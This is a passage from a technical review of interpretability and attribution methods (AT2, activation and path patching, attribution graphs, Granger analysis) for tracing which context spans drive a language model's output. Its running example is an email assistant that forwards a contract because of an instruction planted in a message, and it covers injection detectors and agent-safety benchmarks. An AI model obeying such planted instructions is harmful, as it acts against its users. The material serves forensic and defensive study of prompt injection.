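|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Skipping softmax more than doubled the correlation for short reviews but made almost no difference for long ones. The increase for short reviews came mainly from changes in the middle and later layers. The separation columns come from a different test, which removes words from most to least important and then in the reverse order. A larger gap between the two runs means the method is better at separating important words from unimportant ones.

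For long reviews, both versions of LRP did better on this test than leave-one-out. One likely reason is that long reviews repeat their opinions, so removing any single word has little effect. A method that correlates poorly with leave-one-out effects may therefore still be useful, but it can't predict what removing one word would do. These results come from a small classifier, and models that write text may behave differently.

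### Learning which heads to use

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example in which a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three distances in the article, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would dilute the useful one. AT2, the method introduced in the paper, learns a coefficient for each head instead:

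score(span) = Σₕ *θ*ₕ *A*ₕ(span).

The sum covers every head in every layer. *A*ₕ(span) is the total attention from head *h* to the span's tokens, averaged over the output tokens, and *θ*ₕ is the head's coefficient. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the planted instruction and 0.02 to a greeting, while a second head gives 0.01 to the instruction and 0.80 to the greeting. A plain average ranks the greeting first, by 0.41 to 0.16. With a coefficient of 1 for the first head and 0 for the second, the instruction ranks first, by 0.30 to 0.02.

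The researchers learned the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 examples, they recorded the output's logit under 32 random masks, as in ContextCite. They then chose the coefficients that made the total score of the visible tokens track the logit as closely as possible. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but it is done only once per model.

Explaining a new output then requires no ablations, because AT2 reuses the attention weights from the pass that produced it. If the software did not save those weights, AT2 has to recompute them. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing them took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass. ContextCite needs 32 passes per output with its usual settings, so for texts of similar length, AT2 takes less total compute after about 2,000 outputs.

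The researchers compared AT2 with linear models fitted separately to each output, as in ContextCite, with 32 to 256 masks per fit. They measured accuracy by the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. On summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as the separate fits with many masks. It also beat a gradient-based method and average attention, which did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. The results were similar for a small reasoning model when the spans included the model's own intermediate thoughts.

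Shortening the context to the passages AT2 scored highest also improved the models' answers to questions that required combining two sources. The improvement was larger than when 32-mask fits chose the passages.

Like ContextCite, AT2 can't represent interactions between spans. It also uses only the output's direct attention to each span. If the planted instruction influences the output mainly through the assistant's reasoning, most of the output's attention may go to that reasoning instead of the instruction.

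### Transfer to other tasks

In the researchers' own tests, AT2 coefficients learned from general instruction-following examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. However, the tests used ordinary documents and reasoning problems, and did not include agents reading tool results with planted instructions.

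Other studies find that some heads keep their role across tasks and others don't. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that recognize a task from heads that learn it from examples in the prompt. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied substantially. In Llama models, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads identified on one sentiment dataset reduced accuracy on three other datasets to near zero. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also found some heads that helped across several language pairs.

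The closest evidence on agents comes from Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They extended Attention Tracker, a detector of planted instructions, by learning a weight for each attention head on five datasets. For each head, the detector used the share of attention that went to the user's instruction.

For Qwen2-1.5B, the weights learned from simulated agent tasks were very different from those learned from the other datasets, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17. Two fits to resampled versions of the agent data had a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone does not explain the difference. Heads that attended more to the user's instruction during an attack accounted for 27% of the total squared weight on the agent tasks, but at most 3.6% on the other datasets.

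This analysis covered one small model and only 51 agent examples. Its weights also predict whether an attack is present, while AT2's coefficients predict the effect of removing a span, so AT2's may transfer better. Until someone tests this, an investigator using AT2 on an agent should learn the coefficients from agent transcripts and check some scores by removing the spans.

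## How does patching trace the route from text to output?

Removing a span shows only whether it influenced the output. To find which parts of the model carried that influence, researchers copy an internal state from one run of the model into another. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it only with models whose weights are public.

### Swapping a state between two runs

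Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of a model. For the email assistant, these would be:

1. Run the assistant on the messages with the planted instruction, and save its internal states, such as the output of each attention head at each position.
2. Run it on a matched context, in which a harmless instruction with the same number of tokens replaces the planted one.
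3. Run the matched context again, but overwrite one state with the saved state from the first run. Let the model compute everything after it as usual.

If the assistant is more likely to forward the contract in the third run, the swapped state carries some of the instruction's influence. The investigator repeats this run for every state of interest.

The usual measure is a logit difference. A token's logit is the score that the model gives it before softmax. When the assistant is about to name a tool, the investigator subtracts the summarizing tool's logit from the forwarding tool's logit. The result, *D*, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tools' probabilities. Zhang and Nanda then scale the change:

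effect = (*D* in patched run − *D* in matched run) ÷ (*D* in attacked run − *D* in matched run).

An effect of 0 means the swap did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it reproduced the instruction's whole influence. Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure over a plain probability, which can fail to detect components that work against the output.

An investigator can also copy states the other way, from the matched run into the attacked run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying from the attacked run tests whether a state is sufficient to produce the behavior, while copying into it tests whether the state is necessary. For example, one head might read the instruction in message three and another the copy in message five, with either enough to cause the behavior. Copying one head's state into the matched run will then make the assistant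 forward the contract, but overwriting one head in the attacked run won't stop it from doing so. If each head instead reads half of a split instruction and the assistant needs both halves, copying one head's state won't make it forward the contract, but overwriting one head will stop it.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position after one layer. Suppose that swapping the states at message three has a large effect up to layer 20 and none afterward. The information that affects the output must then have moved from the message to later tokens by layer 20. Patching a late state at the output position can reproduce the whole behavior by itself, because that state already contains the results of earlier layers. This shows that the information reached the output position, but doesn't show which route it took.

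### Blocking what a token can read

Attention knockout cuts the connections between positions instead of editing the states themselves. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the raw attention score between two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax turns that score into a weight of zero.

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J on about 1,200 factual prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They prevented the last position from reading selected earlier words, blocking several neighboring layers at a time. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers.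 The models therefore seem to collect information about the type of fact first and about the subject afterward.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the same method to factual recall in several languages and placed both transfers in layers 10 to 20, with a similar pattern for English and other languages. But the roles of attention and feedforward layers differ between model families, so an investigator can't assume that a route found in one model exists in another. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), disabling early feedforward networks badly damaged recall in GPT and LLaMA models, while disabling early attention layers also did so in Qwen and DeepSeek models.

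For the email assistant, an investigator could block attention from the reply's tokens to message three, a few layers at a time. If the reply stayed the same, that would show only that direct attention to message three was not necessary in those layers. The instruction might have reached the reply through attention in other layers, or through a later token that already contained information from message three.

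A knockout can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the blocked text. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model chooses among described options, therefore includes controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers. For the assistant, a suitable control would block an ordinary message of the same length.

### Following one route at a time

Path patching restricts a swap to chosen routes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it for a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers, such as the inputs of later heads or the final residual stream. It works as follows:

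1. Run the original context and the alternative one, saving every head's output in both.
2. Run the original context again with the sender's output from the alternative run. Freeze every other head at its original output, but recompute the feedforward networks. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original context a final time, giving the receiver the recorded input and computing everything after it normally. Measure the change in the logit difference.

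The frozen heads block every route through a third head, so any change at the receiver must have come from the sender, either directly or through feedforward networks.

In an invented example, the logit difference between forwarding and summarizing is −2 in the matched run and 4 in the attacked run, so the planted instruction shifts it by 6. All of this influence enters the output position through head A. Some of it then goes directly to the output, and some goes through a later head, B. The investigator can add A's signal to the matched run, or remove it from the attacked run, along just one of these routes.

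| Route patched | Increase when added to the matched run | Decrease when removed from the attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| A to output | 1.5 | 2 |
| A to B to output | 4 | 4.5 |
| Both routes together | 6 | 6 |

The total effect is 6, but the effects of the two routes sum to 5.5 when each is added alone and to 6.5 when each is removed alone. The sums differ from the total because 0.5 of the effect arises only when both signals are present, for instance because a feedforward network responds to the combination. Neither single addition includes this 0.5, and both single removals count it. An investigator should report it as an interaction. Ordinary activation patching of head A would have given the total without separating the routes.

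Path patching can also distinguish two circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda say look identical when researchers patch whole components. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching the direct path from A to the output therefore has an effect only in the second circuit.

Wang and colleagues used the method to find out how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something in a sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The researchers worked backward from the output, looking at each stage for the attention heads that fed the ones they had already found. Near the end, three "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to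 make the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary". When the researchers neutralized every attention head outside a set of 26 but left the feedforward networks intact, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference between the two names.

The heads that steer the name movers carry both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. In tests that altered each signal separately, position had more than twice the effect of the name. The heads receive this position from earlier heads, not by attending to the first "John". A head may therefore control whether the model uses a span without attending to it, and an attention map can't show this.

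Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum:

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat these as four separate inputs. They leave the original text on the paths that a hypothesis calls important and put the alternative text on all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Their score is

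proportion explained = 1 − (average change with alternative text on the unimportant paths ÷ average change with it on all paths).

In the invented example, the hypothesis that only the route through B matters would score 1 − 2/6, or 67%.

One study tested the standard account of how models continue repeated text, as when a model completes a second "N" as "Nathan" because that name appeared earlier. In this account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses those marks to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. Even in a model with only two layers and no feedforward networks, the simplest version of this account explained only 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths that carry information from more of the recent tokens, and paths for a separate tendency to repeat earlier words, raised this to 73.5%.

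A high score doesn't show that the chosen paths are the only ones involved. If the output is determined by a majority of ten identical components, any six of them can fully explain the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their score as a measure of sufficiency.

### Estimating every patch at once

Activation patching needs one forward pass for each state. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron states for a 1,024-token prompt. For a 100,000-token prompt it would have about 260 billion, and each pass would take much longer.

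Attribution patching estimates all these effects with derivatives:

estimated effect = (state in matched run − state in attacked run) · ∂*D*/∂state.

The dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The derivative comes from the attacked run, and the formula assumes that *D* changes at a constant rate between the two states.

This assumption often fails for attention. Suppose a head compares only two tokens, and the instruction's raw score exceeds the other token's by 6, giving the instruction an attention weight of 0.998. If a patch changes the gap from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the formula gives a fall of only 0.02 because the derivative at 6 is so small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using derivatives only for the later steps.

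Effects that nearly cancel cause another failure. If a state raises *D* by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5. Overestimating the indirect part by about 11% makes the estimate zero. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation with the derivatives through one layer set to zero. They do this for each layer in turn, then average the absolute values of the estimates. The version with both corrections is called AtP*.

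| Method | What one test covers | Cost of a full search |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One component at one token | One forward pass per component per token |
| Attention knockout | One span in one group of layers | One forward pass per span per group of layers |
| Path patching | One sender and one receiver | Two forward passes per pair, after the initial runs |
| Attribution patching | All components at all tokens | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
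| AtP* | All components at all tokens | As above, plus less than two forward passes and up to one backward pass per layer |

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but they form 9,504 pairs in which one head comes before the other. If the investigator also distinguishes positions, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a shortlist and checking the highest-ranked states with real patches. These checks catch false alarms but not missed states, so the researchers also patch random groups of the remaining states to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. In their tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important states with far fewer passes than the alternatives. However, the prompts were short and the states were small. The approximation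 may be worse for larger parts of the model, such as a whole layer, because the response to a larger change is less likely to be linear.

A shortlist of single states can also miss effects that depend on several states together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect often differed from the sum of the separate effects. Testing every combination is impractical for all but the smallest sets, since the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triples.

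Yan and colleagues instead give each component a value between 0 (original state) and 1 (replacement state). They use derivatives to adjust all the values together, with a penalty that pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1. On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, this method was 229 times faster than a greedy search and came close to its results. It was also 1.76 times faster than picking the components with the largest individual effects, and it found better sets of components. The models tested are old and small, and the method searches for components that matter across a dataset, whereas an investigator usually has one incident to explain.

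### Attribution graphs

A list of important heads and neurons may still be hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's feedforward networks using features. Features are learned units, of which only about a hundred are active at each token, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. An attribution graph shows how the input tokens and active features affected one another and the output on a particular prompt. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

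*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s*, and *w* adds up every linear route from *s* to *t*. The arrows entering a feature add up to its total input.

In one example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote the word's first letter. Full graphs can have millions of arrows even for short prompts, so the researchers typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes. This reduces the behavior explained by 20%.

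An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. In tests on an 18-layer model, the substitute and the original predicted the same most likely next token on only 50% of prompts, from a set that excluded easy tokens. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to each graph that make the outputs match exactly on the graph's prompt, but the mechanisms may still differ. They check this by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects and predictions generally agreed, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models.

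The original graphs also hold attention weights fixed, so they can show that information moved from message three to the reply, but not why the model attended to message three. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain this. A head computes its raw attention score by comparing a query from the reading position with a key from the position it might read. If each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, so researchers can list which pairs raised or lowered it. They can also calculate how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph.

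The researchers tried this on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The old graph showed only that "Sally" was copied from its earlier appearance. The new one showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in those heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

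Positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attended to message three may require explaining why it did not attend to message four. Kamath and colleagues can calculate scores for all positions but still have to look for important competitors by hand. The new graphs also no longer have exact linear arrows through feedforward networks.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable components. The head attends strongly when the query and key align within these components. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* also looks for a small number of features that account for a head's attention, and proves that the features it identifies causally affect that attention.

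### Dependence on the matched run

Patching explains the difference between two runs, so it misses any component that responds the same way to both contexts. If the matched context contains a harmless instruction, patching may find the components that distinguish forwarding from replying, but not those that recognize an instruction. Replacing the planted text with an ordinary sentence would reveal both groups. Changing only the address would isolate the components that carry it.

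Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw this effect with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. Adding random noise to the input of one head lowered the chance of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Changing the number in the head's input instead left the chance at 88.0%. The head apparently helps recognize that a number is present, whichever number it is.

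Zhang and Nanda found that how researchers create the matched run can change their conclusions. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a group of feedforward layers looked two to five times more important when they added noise to the subject than when they replaced it with a similar one. On the task with Mary and John, the two methods identified different sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words because the result is still ordinary text. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with narrow changes that isolate one property, then confirming the proposed circuit on a wider range of prompts.

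A circuit that explains a model's behavior on one pair of contexts may not explain it on others. This matters less to an investigator explaining a single incident than to a researcher studying how a model handles planted instructions in general.

### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the model's logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads took over the copying, so the original heads looked almost unnecessary even though they normally did it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed these backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

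Heimersheim and Nanda reply that backups usually compensate only partly. They cite a study in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% visible. But the visible part can be much smaller, as it was for the name movers. Searching for combinations of heads also exposed gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Removing certain sets of heads had very different effects on the circuit and on the full model, differing by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

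Freezing helps because a frozen backup can't respond to the change. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally", but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

The same technique could help determine which copy of a planted instruction the assistant used. The investigator would keep all attention weights as they were in the attacked run and replace only the information coming from message three, then do the same for message five. This measures each copy's part in the original computation, whereas deletion measures what the assistant would do without that copy. Even with attention frozen, the copies can still be redundant. If one copy is enough to bring a later layer to its maximum response, replacing the information from the other may change nothing.

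### Edits that create unnatural states

A patched model may use pathways it would never use on real text. Setting a head's output to zero is especially risky because zero may be far from anything the head normally produces. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, warns that zeroing always creates unfamiliar states.

Noise causes a similar problem. On real sentences, one early head in GPT-2 small helps detect the repeated "John". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to that word, the head largely stopped attending to the earlier "John", and it appeared clearly harmful on two of their three measures. They suspect the noise broke the mechanism they were trying to measure.

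Swapping states between two realistic runs reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If an investigator patches head A's state from the run with the planted instruction into a run where message three is harmless, later layers receive a combination of states that may never occur naturally. Those layers could produce the attacker's action by an unusual route, which the investigator would mistake for the normal one.

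Researchers can independently check a proposed route by using it to predict what happens when only the text changes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small avoids repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly favor "John" more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift. The model then preferred "John" to "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the test used ordinary sentences and did not directly alter the model's internal states.

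## Which neuroscience methods carry over to language models?

Lesions and stimulation carry over well to language models, where researchers can apply them more precisely than in a brain. Methods that infer influence from recordings carry over poorly, because neuroscientists rely on them only for want of a way to rerun a brain with one thing changed, and a researcher with a model's weights can rerun the model that way. The first five rows of the table describe methods for brains, and the last four methods for language models.

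| Method | What the researcher observes or changes | Main assumption | What it estimates | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional connectivity, including component analysis | Observes activity | Parts that are active together work together | Statistical dependence | One set of recordings | Two parts with the same input appear linked |
| Granger causality and transfer entropy | Observes activity over time | The recording includes every common driver | Gain in prediction | Two predictions per pair | Hidden drivers and regular rhythms create false links |
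| Dynamic causal modeling | Observes activity, often in several conditions | One candidate model is close to the truth | Strength of direct connections | One fit per candidate model | Every candidate omits the real driver |
| Single lesions and stimulation | Silences or activates one part | The rest of the system stays normal | Total effect of that part | One repeated experiment per part | Redundancy or compensation hides the part's role |
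| Shapley analysis of lesions | Removes many combinations of parts | Badly damaged systems are informative | Average contribution | Thousands of lesions | Different roles receive the same score |
| Leave-one-out context removal | Deletes one span | The shortened context is still normal text | Effect of the span when all others are present | One pass per span | Copies hide each other |
| ContextCite | Deletes random sets of spans | Few spans matter, and their effects add up | Average effect over random deletions | 32 or more passes per output | Many copies or complex combinations |
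| Attention weights and gradients | Observes weights or derivatives | These predict the effect of removal | How much a head reads, or the response to a tiny change | At most one backward pass | Later layers ignore what a head read |
| Activation and path patching | Replaces internal states | The matched run differs only where it should | Effect carried by a component or route | One pass per state, two per pair | Backup components and unnatural states |

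### What a transformer makes easier

In a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers therefore don't have to infer the direction of an influence from its timing, as they do with brain recordings, where measurement noise can make the direction appear reversed. The architecture also gives them a complete wiring diagram, but like the diagram of the worm C. elegans, it doesn't show which routes matter in a particular case.

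*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) lists common drivers, indirect paths and noise as the main threats to Granger estimates. With open weights, researchers can record every internal state exactly, which removes the noise and leaves no hidden drivers inside the model. Common drivers and indirect paths remain, because nearly every state depends on the same text.

Dynamic causal modeling is mostly unnecessary for open language models, because researchers already know their equations and parameters. However, its comparison of experimental conditions carries over. *Dynamic Causal Models of Time-Varying Connectivity* (2024) describes how the method attributes a difference in brain responses between conditions to changes in particular connections. Patching explains the difference between two runs in much the same way.

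Researchers can also start every lesion from the same undamaged model, so the model can't learn to compensate between trials. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) introduces a method that adds one adjustable parameter per attention head and scores whether the head helps with a task, interferes with it or is irrelevant. The method takes minutes on models with billions of parameters. The same head could help or interfere depending on which other heads were active, so single lesions give an incomplete picture, as they did in the Space Invaders network.

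An agent's run is harder to repeat exactly, because the software around the model also has a state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment with randomly failing tools at 24 points and continued from each one, using a fixed rule in place of a language model. The copies restored from the same point always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

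An investigator would have missed the problem by comparing only the restored copies or by looking only at the final grade, which never changed. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, in which case the investigator has to compare averages over many runs.

An agent's actions also change the world outside its context. Suppose the planted instruction made the email assistant delete a message and then forward the contract. If the investigator removes the instruction from the history but leaves the message deleted, the test measures only the direct effect of reading the instruction, in a situation that might never have arisen without it. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the instruction arrived.

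### Why Granger causality fails within one run

Suppose attention head A in layer 10 reads the planted instruction, and head B in layer 20 uses A's output. Patching A would change B's output. Without patching, an analyst could treat token positions as moments in time and test whether A's output helps predict B's, given all the other states in earlier layers.

It can't help. The model computes A's output from the residual stream that enters layer 10, and that stream is among the other states. An ideal predictor can therefore work out what A did without seeing A, and can go on to work out B exactly:

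error variance without A = 0,
error variance with A = 0.

For every component in the model, however large its effect, the Granger score is ln(0/0), which is undefined, and the transfer entropy is zero. *Causality indices for bivariate time series data* (2021) uses the term "separability" for the assumption that fails here, which is that the cause must contain information about the effect that is available nowhere else. Deterministic systems do not always satisfy this assumption.

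Leaving the lower layers out of the calculation would bring back some prediction error, but also the problem of common drivers. If a third head, C, reads the same instruction, C's output will help predict B's even if B never uses C's output.

A linear regression would also leave some error, because it can't reproduce the model's calculations. Adding A might reduce that error, but the score would partly measure the regression's shortcomings. Jonas and Kording probably obtained Granger scores from a deterministic microprocessor for a similar reason. They averaged the activity of whole regions, which discarded the details needed for perfect prediction.

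*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) gives a simpler case, in which two series, X and Y, each copy the other's last value at every step. If X starts at 1 and Y at 0, both alternate between 0 and 1. Y's own past predicts Y perfectly, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero, even though changing X at any step would change Y at the next. *Causality Networks* (2014) states the general rule that if a series is a deterministic function of its own past, no other series can Granger-cause it.

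Neuroscientists face a milder version of this problem when they align recordings around an event, such as a brief burst of activity. An influence that is nearly identical each time shifts the average response but leaves little randomness for transfer entropy to detect. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) concludes that analysts need a baseline condition without the event. In patching, the matched run provides that baseline.

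### What variation across runs restores

Prediction becomes informative again when something varies, which can be either the prompt or the tokens that the software samples.

An analyst can compare many prompts, some with a planted instruction and some without, to check whether the instruction's presence predicts forwarding. But the prompts may differ in other ways. In an invented example, half of a company's accounts belong to people who often have documents forwarded, and the assistant forwards something in 50% of their runs, compared with 2% of runs in the other accounts. Suppose the planted instruction has no effect, but attackers prefer the first group, so the instruction appears in 80% of that group's runs and 20% of the other group's. The assistant will then forward something in 40% of runs with the instruction and 12% of runs without it. Account type is a common driver of both the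 instruction's presence and the forwarding, like the unrecorded neuron D. If the analyst randomly chooses which prompts contain the instruction, the false link disappears, but the study becomes the same kind of experiment as ContextCite.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a confounder of this sort in ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent runs for testing safety. The benchmark's designers had placed the harmful text in responses from online services in 84.6% of the classified tasks, and such responses carried it in 84.9% of the classified successful attacks. The high share among successful attacks is therefore not evidence that agents are especially ready to trust these responses. After adjustment for the type of behavior and attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for online services as for local sources such as files, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show whether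 the source of the text made any difference.

Sampling many outputs from one prompt can show which of the assistant's own steps mattered. Each token depends on the text before it and a random draw, so if two continuations start from identical text, only the draw separates them at the branching point. Comparing many such branches amounts to a randomized experiment. But if an investigator runs the assistant 1,000 times on the same five messages, the runs can't show what message three does, because the messages never vary.

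Comparing whole runs is less reliable. An early sentence about urgency might make the assistant both write "the client needs this today" and forward the contract. The later sentence would then be correlated with forwarding without causing it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by resampling one step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its tests used synthetic examples with known causes. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses branching runs to study agents under prompt injection. Both methods work only if the investigator can rerun the agent.

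### Functional networks inside language models

Some researchers have treated a language model's activity as if it were a brain scan. Studies of fMRI often use independent component analysis, which describes a recording as a mixture of a few sources:

*X* = *AS*.

*X* is the recorded activity, *S* contains the sources' activity over time, and *A* gives how strongly each source appears in each part of the brain. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the outputs of feedforward networks in three models, with tokens in place of moments in time. They called the neurons that contributed most to one component a functional network.

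They then masked ten of these networks in a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news articles. This removed less than 2% of the neurons but lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 55.6%. Masking a random 15% of neurons lowered it only to 84.9%. Masking just one of the ten networks, which had 36 neurons, lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while masking any one of six others lowered it by at most 2.2 percentage points. Component analysis identified neurons that were active together, but they had to mask the groups to find out which ones the model's accuracy depended on.

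Random neurons are also a weak control because the networks consist of unusually active neurons. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking ten networks reduced accuracy to zero on several tests, including a two-choice test where guessing would score about half. The model had apparently stopped giving usable answers, so these results are weak evidence about any particular ability. The networks were also less consistent in larger models. GPT-2's networks often reappeared in new texts, but ChatGLM3-6B's almost never did. Liu and colleagues suspect that ten components were too few for a model of that size.

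The same group later used functional networks to detect whether one model was derived from another (*FNF*; Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). They gave two models the same texts, extracted 64 networks from each, and averaged the activity of each network's neurons at every token. They then looked for the pair of networks, one from each model, whose activity had the highest rank correlation. For LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the correlation was 0.949. Unrelated models did not show such consistent alignment.

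This may be useful for identifying copied models. It also shows that functional connectivity can be strong without any causal influence. The two models ran separately, so neither could affect the other. Their activity rose and fell together because they were related and read the same text.

Other studies relate such patterns to a model's performance. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses correlations between neurons across tokens to predict how well a model will do. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links attention heads with similar activity and measures whether the resulting graph is a "small world", with tight clusters but short paths between any two heads. Models with a higher small-world score tended to reason better, as did versions of one model from later in training. These links between neurons or heads have no direction, and neither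 study examines which part of a context led to an output.

*Visualising Information Flow in Word Embeddings with Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (2026) adapts a method for mapping nerve fibers to estimate how much of the "information diffusion" in each layer runs between tokens and how much runs between layers. The estimate uses only the model's vectors, and the paper doesn't test what happens when a token changes.

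### Transformers that analyze other data

Other studies train transformers to infer what caused what in data such as neural recordings. Their results describe those data, not how a language model uses its context.

In *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) simulated 160 networks of neurons with known connections. They trained transformers to predict each network's next step, then used the attention weights to infer the connections. This worked about as well as standard Granger analysis in networks of 5 or 10 neurons, and better in networks of 20 or 40. They stress that their design kept each neuron's history separate until the final attention step. A language model mixes information from different tokens starting in its first layer, so this result does not support reading its attention weights in the same way.

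In *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024) used a method closer to context removal. They trained a transformer to forecast several variables, then masked one at a time without retraining and compared the prediction errors. On synthetic data with ten variables, the method scored 0.78 for separating real links from absent ones, against 0.63 for standard Granger analysis and 0.5 for chance. Masking a variable intervenes on the forecasting model, but it gives only predictive evidence about the process that produced the data.

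The most ambitious argument is in Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, variable *j* directly influences variable *i* after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

E[ (∂ log *p*(*x*ᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂*x*ⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)² ] > 0.

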